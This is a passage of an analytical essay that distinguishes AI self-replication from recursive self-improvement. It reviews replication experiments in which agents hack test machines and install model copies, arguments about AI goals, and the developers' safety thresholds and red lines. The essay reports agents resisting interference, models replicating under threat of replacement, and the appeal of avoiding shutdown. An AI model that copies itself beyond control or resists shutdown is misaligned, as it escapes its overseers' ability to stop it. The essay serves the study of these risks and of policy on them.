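He also argues that AI evolution could be extremely fast, because it depends on the number of generations and not on how long they take. If AIs modified themselves 1,000 times an hour, they would go through about 700 million generations in 80 years. But selection can't favor one version over another until their results differ. If a company compares its agents by quarterly profit, it makes only 320 comparisons in 80 years, however often the agents rewrite their code. A quick automated test would allow far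 more comparisons, but selection would then favor whatever the test measured.

### Press coverage in September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His warning brought recursive self-improvement, or "RSI", to wide attention. As the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reports it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the warning concerned improvement and did not depend on copying.

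Two weeks later the news site Axios published an explainer, *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), with the one-line summary "Recent cyber threats rattling the AI world hint at RSI". Scribner defines RSI as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance, and mentions that security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in July. In another incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, agents showed signs of resisting interference so that they could keep operating.

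Neither incident is much evidence of RSI. A model that helps people break into a company is good at hacking, and an agent that resists interference may be hard to stop. An agent that broke into other companies' computers could use them to run more copies of itself, but that would increase N without making the model better. Evidence of RSI would have to involve a model making a better model, or at least finding a better way to train one. The summary goes straight from dangerous behavior to improvement, without copying as an intermediate step.

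The article is more careful than its summary. Scribner says that RSI hasn't arrived, and cites critics who think the current excitement is about automated coding. He treats copying as a separate concern about systems that can already improve themselves. If they could also copy themselves, competition might favor the ones best at acquiring computing power and money. He is right about what selection would favor, and he doesn't claim that copying leads to improvement. Scribner also cites research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. A successor can therefore inherit traits from an earlier model without being a copy of it, so heritable variation in AI doesn't require self-replication.

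Klainerman's October essay uses replication to argue against self-improvement. Biologists have tried for 70 years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which he calls "a more modest problem" than building an AI that continually improves itself. They have made many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He thinks AI is in a similar position, since people have improved particular parts of AI systems without creating a process that keeps going unaided.

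This argument is reasonable as a claim about autonomy, because AI systems still depend on people for chips, power and objectives. It is much weaker as a claim about difficulty, because it treats replication as an easier stage on the way to improvement. AlphaZero improved enormously without being able to replicate, and replication in software is easy enough that self-copying programs have arisen from random code. The difficulty of assembling a living cell comes from chemistry, so we can't use it to estimate how hard it is to improve a program.

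### Why people confuse the two

One reason is vocabulary. Von Neumann used "explosive" for machines that build ever more complex machines, and Good used "intelligence explosion" for machines that design ever better ones. But "explosion" is also a natural word for a population that doubles every day. Both kinds of growth can even follow the same equation:

dN/dt = rN  and  dc/dt = kc

The two curves have the same shape, but r depends on how quickly a machine can build a copy, while k depends on how quickly someone or something finds better designs. If a sorter copies itself once a day, we know r but can't work out k from it. Kurzweil's reply to Joy describes both kinds of growth. He compares runaway replicators to a cancer, and a few paragraphs later he describes "double exponential growth" in technology, which he attributes to many different technological processes.

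Biology also helps explain why these accounts moved from copying to improvement. In living things, copying and evolution always occur together, because DNA picks up occasional errors and organisms compete for food and space. Our own ancestors became much more intelligent, and people can easily mistake that for the normal result, but bacteria have been copying themselves for billions of years and most of their descendants are still bacteria. Machines that copy themselves also need not evolve, because designers can prevent heritable variation.

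A commenter on dryriver's post objected that people who fear self-replicating machines are projecting "the competitive survival behavior of human beings" onto them, and that a machine would behave that way only if someone programmed it to. That second claim is too strong, because parasites that nobody had programmed evolved among the replicators in Tierra. Biology is a good guide to what can happen when copies vary and compete, but not to whether the copies of a particular machine will do either.

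Writers often list self-replication and self-improvement together because each hazard would make the other worse. A million copies of a dangerous machine are more dangerous than one, and a more capable machine may be better at making copies. This is a good reason to worry about both, but evidence that a machine can do one is not evidence that it can do the other.

### Would an agent that copies itself also improve itself?

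Another argument connects copying and improvement through an agent's motives instead of evolution. Extra copies or greater capability would probably help an agent do more of whatever it is trying to do. An agent with reason to copy itself therefore seems to have equal reason to improve itself. This is a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any final goal.

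In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that the case for expecting AI to improve itself is weaker than it looks. People fear highly capable AI because it might not share their goals and they might be unable to stop it. In his view, an AI would have the same reasons to fear an improved successor.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts taking apart the hardware that the first one runs on. Giving both the same goal may not solve the problem, because they become rivals if each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself.

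Even if an AI and its successor are trained on the same objective, they may end up with different goals. Suppose the first AI learned to make clips by bending metal and came to value bending for its own sake. Its successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. Salib cites an experiment that shows how training can produce an unintended goal. An AI trained to open chests learned to collect every key it could find, since keys were scarce in training. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

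An AI that knew how to give its successor the right goals could improve itself safely. But Salib thinks that giving a successor the right goals is harder than improving AI, and that recognizing the danger is easier than either. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore understand the risk before it knew how to remove it, and would choose to wait. So in 2024 he predicted that progress would level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

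Progress hasn't leveled off, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has helped speed it up. This doesn't refute Salib's argument about motives, because people direct the work and the models may have no stable goals to protect. But it means AI can help improve its successors without having decided that this is in its interest.

The idea that a machine might fear its own products is much older. Taylor describes Edmond Hamilton's 1926 story *The Metal Giants*, in which an artificial brain turns on the professor who made it and builds an army of huge machines. The brain gives them some intelligence but takes care not to make them "powerful enough to revolt against it".

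Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One reader replied that people improve themselves all the time without much fear, for example through medication or practice. The reader suggested that an AI could begin with changes that seem safe, such as faster processors or a built-in calculator, and use its new abilities to check riskier ones. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought these were less likely to transform an AI's capabilities.

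The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on real software bugs by changing its tools and working methods while keeping the same language model. Such changes seem less likely to alter an agent's goals than retraining would. But they may eventually stop producing gains, and Salib's concern about altered goals would then apply to whatever method came next.

Another reader suggested that an AI could change itself gradually and restore a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib replied that a version with new goals would act to keep them, so it would not restore the backup. The AI could leave an unchanged copy of itself in charge of the backup, but that copy might be unable to stop a much more capable new version.

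A third reader objected that self-improvement needn't involve a new AI taking charge, and listed "spin up more copies" among the alternatives. The reader was counting an increase in the number of copies as self-improvement. The objection also raises the useful question of whether copying avoids the danger that Salib describes.

An improved successor is dangerous to the original because it may be stronger and have different goals. An exact copy starts with the same goals and capability, so it poses much less danger. Suppose an agent sorts 100 parcels a day and aims to have as many sorted as possible, no matter who sorts them. With an exact copy, the total is 200. An improved successor could sort 200 by itself, but with a 40 per cent chance that it will have some other goal and scrap the original, the expected total is 0.6 × 200 = 120. Both options could double the output, but copying is much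 the better choice. If the chance of a bad successor were above 50 per cent, the agent would do better to leave itself as it is than to build one, but it would still have good reason to copy itself.

Salib sees two problems with exact copies as well. First, large groups can behave in ways that their members don't want, as companies and governments sometimes do. Second, an agent's goal may refer to the agent itself. His example is an AI called AI1 with the goal "maximize the metal that AI1 bends". If AI1 copies itself, he says, it "simply births a competitor". He expects goals of this kind to be common, because training rewards an AI for what it does, not for what others do.

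The example works only if the goal means "the metal that I bend". If the goal named AI1 instead, an exact copy of AI1 would have the same goal and would help the original. With "I", the goal refers to a different machine in each copy, so the two become rivals even though their code is identical. If the sorting agent's goal counts only the parcels it sorts itself, and only 100 arrive each day, a copy will take about half of them. This agent has good reason not to copy itself, but it could still benefit from a label reader that makes fewer mistakes.

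An agent may have reason to copy itself but not to improve itself, or the reverse, depending on its goals and on how far it trusts its successor. If an agent copies itself, we can't conclude that it would also try to improve itself.

Exact copies also diverge if they keep learning. One reader proposed that an AI could delete each copy after a short time or a single task, and bar copies from making further copies, so that their goals never drifted far from its own. This seems workable for an agent that cares only about the total number of parcels sorted. It is riskier if each copy cares about its own work, because a copy would then have a reason to avoid deletion. But Salib notes that an AI may be able to predict what an exact copy of itself will do, so even rival copies might cooperate more easily than two strangers would.

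## How AI tests, safety thresholds and rules treat the two

Researchers can test whether an AI agent is able to copy itself, whether or not it would choose to. An agent consists of a language model's weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training), its instructions, and the software that lets it act. To copy the agent, a person or program puts the same weights and software on another computer and runs them there. N rises by one, and c stays the same. A copy on slower chips takes longer to answer, and a copy with its weights rounded to fit a smaller computer may be slightly worse.

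### The Fudan University studies

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI systems to replicate themselves on the computer they were running on. The system that used Meta's Llama 3.1 model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10. With so few trials, a result of 5 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 24 to 76 per cent.

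A trial counted as a success only if the replica had the same functionality as the original, kept running and didn't depend on the original. Among the failures, one system shut down the program that ran its own model, and another started a dummy program in place of the replica's model.

The team later tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), and 11 of them could replicate. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion, and only systems that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded. More capable models were therefore better at copying themselves. The study gives no evidence that copying makes models more capable, because companies had trained the larger models separately and none of them came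 from a smaller model copying itself.

One criticism of both studies is that the systems mostly followed instructions, on computers they could already use, with models that anyone can download. The 2025 study also describes cases of a system copying itself without an explicit instruction, though in scenarios the team had built for the purpose.

The 2024 paper has a more serious problem. In its abstract, it calls self-replication "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings", but by its own definition a replica is no smarter than the original. It also warns there of an uncontrolled population of AIs. The trials are relevant to that warning, which is about N.

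### Separate skills and complete chains

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, divided replication into skills in its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as covering four areas: acquiring resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

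A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would get about the same score. RepliBench also never required a model to carry out all the steps of replication in sequence. If replication takes four steps and a model manages each one half the time, it will complete all four in about 6 per cent of attempts.

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. Each agent had to break into a deliberately insecure test computer and start a working copy of a model there. The table gives some of the results. Its last column excludes runs in which an agent refused to take part.

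| Agent | Model it installed | Successes in all runs | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 59 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 40 | 81% |

In the last two rows, the agents installed a Qwen model because they had no access to the weights of GPT-5.4 or Claude, which their developers keep private. These rows therefore don't show self-replication. In von Neumann's terms, the agent is a constructor that builds some other machine X. Here X is apparently less capable than its constructor, since Claude completed the task far more often than the Qwen model did.

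The test does show how quickly this skill has improved. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, compared with 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 nine months later. Anthropic achieved this gain by developing new models, not by copying the old one.

Air and colleagues also had replicas of Qwen3.5-122B make further replicas. The success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Each step used a different target, so the falling rates aren't a fair test of whether capability is lost from parent to offspring. Air and colleagues report that replicas "mostly retain" the original's abilities. A stricter check would give parent and replica the same target and hardware. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one computer to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

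The test setting was artificially easy, because each computer had a single weakness and no further defenses, and the agents knew which computer to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find a vulnerable computer with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The growth of N also depends on how long each copy survives. With a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy needs three attempts on average to produce one successor. If defenders usually remove copies before their third attempt, the population will shrink.

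### The October 2026 result

The newest test appears in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), in which two Anthropic researchers considered whether small models could spread across cheaper hardware in homes, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps from these tests, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

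Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think the number of copies might then double every few days, with no central point where anyone could shut them all down. In this forecast, developers first make small models more capable, which then enables the models to copy themselves.

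Researchers often call this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", and "adaptation" is easy to mistake for improvement. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. But it would do so with abilities it already had. Unless it saved what it learned and passed it on, the next copy would have to work it out again.

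A model that can replicate itself may never try to. Air and colleagues cite the UK institute's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and that its evaluations recorded no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have prompted attempts by putting models under pressure, for example by telling them they would be replaced.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one such test, in which an agent had to keep a service available while something kept terminating the running copies. The experimenters measured whether the agent noticed the threat, replicated and completed its task, and how often it made more copies than it should. They found a "critical gap" between the raw ability to replicate and a correct response under pressure. An agent can replicate well and still do its job badly by making far too many copies.

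### What tests of AI research measure

An agent passes a replication test if a working copy is running at the end, and fails otherwise. It could pass every time and still be unable to suggest one change that would improve its successor. Tests of AI research ability instead grade how well agents solve problems. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven problems, such as making a piece of AI software run faster, and none requires an agent to copy itself. The best agents at the time outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had much longer.

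A good score on a research test doesn't show how much an agent would improve the next model, and neither do OpenAI's figures for the tasks its agents complete unaided.

Scores on both kinds of test will probably rise together, because replication and AI research both require an agent to write software, fix errors and keep working for hours. This doesn't mean that either ability produces the other.

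### Developers' thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the protections each one would require. Anthropic (2023) called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Air and colleagues, the first version made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards.

A forum commenter in 2023 misunderstood such a threshold, taking the heading "Autonomy and replication" in a scaling policy to cover recursive self-improvement as well. The mistake is understandable because "autonomy" is a broad word, but a model can help people design a better successor without acting autonomously or leaving the company's computers. The commenter was mainly worried that outsiders might use the model to improve their own systems. Testing whether the model can copy itself would not address that worry, since the outsiders need only ask it questions.

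The early tests also did not separate replication from research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion, quotes a warning threshold that consisted of five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. This measured general skill at long tasks, so it gave an early warning about both abilities.

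Anthropic separated self-replication from self-improvement in October 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made autonomous AI research one of two key thresholds, and Air and colleagues report that replication became a "checkpoint" that no longer required the stronger safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels, the lower for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and the higher for one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026, dropped replication from the list of abilities that trigger the stronger safeguards, according to Air and colleagues.

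Version 3.0's research threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers weren't sure what had to double. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In the growth model, that means doubling dc/dt rather than the research labor that goes into it. If λ is below 1, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall short of the threshold.

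Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research level, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. That doesn't settle whether the company has crossed the newer threshold, because the policy compares progress with the period from 2018 to 2024.

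Anthropic's other publications also describe self-improvement in terms of capability. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark on systems that could "design, build and train more capable successors". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents this as a possible future stage, after today's agents that run code and delegate work to other agents. An agent that delegates work to copies of itself has raised N but hasn't reached that stage.

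OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put replication and self-improvement in one category, "model autonomy". A model could reach the highest level either by surviving and replicating with minimal human instruction or by doing AI research entirely by itself. The second version, from April 2025, gave self-improvement its own category. Air and colleagues note that it moved replication to a list of topics for further research, so replication no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

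That version may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, still discusses recursive self-improvement under its own heading. OpenAI says it aims to find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". This would guard against unsupervised improvement, but people could approve every new design and still have no control over copies running on someone else's computers.

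Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, treated self-replication and self-improvement separately. It had an autonomy threshold for models that could obtain resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves, and other thresholds for AI research. The February 2025 version dropped the autonomy threshold and kept the research thresholds.

All three companies have therefore put more emphasis on AI research than on replication, even as models have become much better at replicating. Part of the reason may be that protecting a model's weights from theft also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But securing a company's own weights doesn't prevent the kind of spread seen in the Palisade test, where Claude didn't need its own weights because it could install a publicly available model.

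### The wording of rules and statements

Thousands of researchers and public figures, including Stephen Hawking, endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California. Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Although the title names only self-improvement, the text separates the two with "or", and "quality" and "quantity" correspond closely to c and N.

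Pan and colleagues cite the principle in their 2024 paper as a warning that self-replication and self-improvement are sufficient for AI to outsmart people one day. The principle contains no such prediction, and a system that only replicates falls under it on the basis of quantity alone.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several "red lines". Under the one on "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes both "exact copies of itself" and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The single prohibition covers two separate hazards and makes clear that an exact copy need not be an improvement.

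The red line concerns what a system is able to do, so a system can cross it without misbehaving. The Fudan team told its systems to replicate, so they had human approval, but they did it without assistance. On a literal reading, they had crossed the line on replication, as the title of the 2024 paper claims, but not the line on improvement. Qwen3.6-27B has also crossed the replication line, and anyone can download it, so a ban on the ability to replicate would now be very hard to enforce.

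Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act's binding articles, lists possible systemic risks from general-purpose AI models. One is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". This entry covers both copying and training, but the recital doesn't say that either leads to the other. Training another model isn't necessarily improvement, since the new model may be smaller and worse. Some improvement also involves no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own tools and kept the same language model, so the entry doesn't clearly cover it.

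In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. The warning is about improvement, but the principle is broad enough to also apply to copying.

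### One rule or two?

The best argument for a joint rule is that copying and improvement can both weaken human control. People may be unable to find and shut down every copy of a system that has spread, or to understand or restrain one that has become much more capable. Each can also aid the other. In the Fudan and Palisade tests, more capable models were better at replicating, and in the growth model, more copies speed up improvement if they can do research.

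A joint rule also closes a loophole that separate rules would leave. If an agent makes a slightly different successor that performs about as well, its developer could argue that the successor is neither an exact copy nor an improvement. The IDAIS wording covers this case because it includes new systems of "similar" ability.

Self-replication and self-improvement have different warning signs. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual use of computer chips as possible signs of replication, though both are common in ordinary AI work. Self-improvement could happen entirely on a company's own computers, with everyone's permission and no unusual transfers. Its signs would be a faster rise in test scores, or AI doing a growing share of the research that produces the next model.

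The remedies differ too. Pausing training could slow improvement but wouldn't stop copies already running elsewhere, while better security could keep a model from spreading but wouldn't slow research inside the company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that other hazards, such as misuse and organizational failure, may interact but need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards, so combining them into a single measure of risk would be a mistake.

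A joint test for self-replication and self-improvement would be worse than a joint rule. A company that used replication as its only warning sign could miss a model that was excellent at AI research but couldn't copy itself. It might also impose research safeguards on a small model that could copy itself but couldn't help improve AI design.

Broad principles can reasonably cover both self-replication and self-improvement if they name each one, but tests and thresholds should be separate. Crossing one threshold could still be a reason to test for the other, particularly when a model crosses the research threshold. Such a model is probably good enough at software to install copies of itself, and each copy would also be able to do research.
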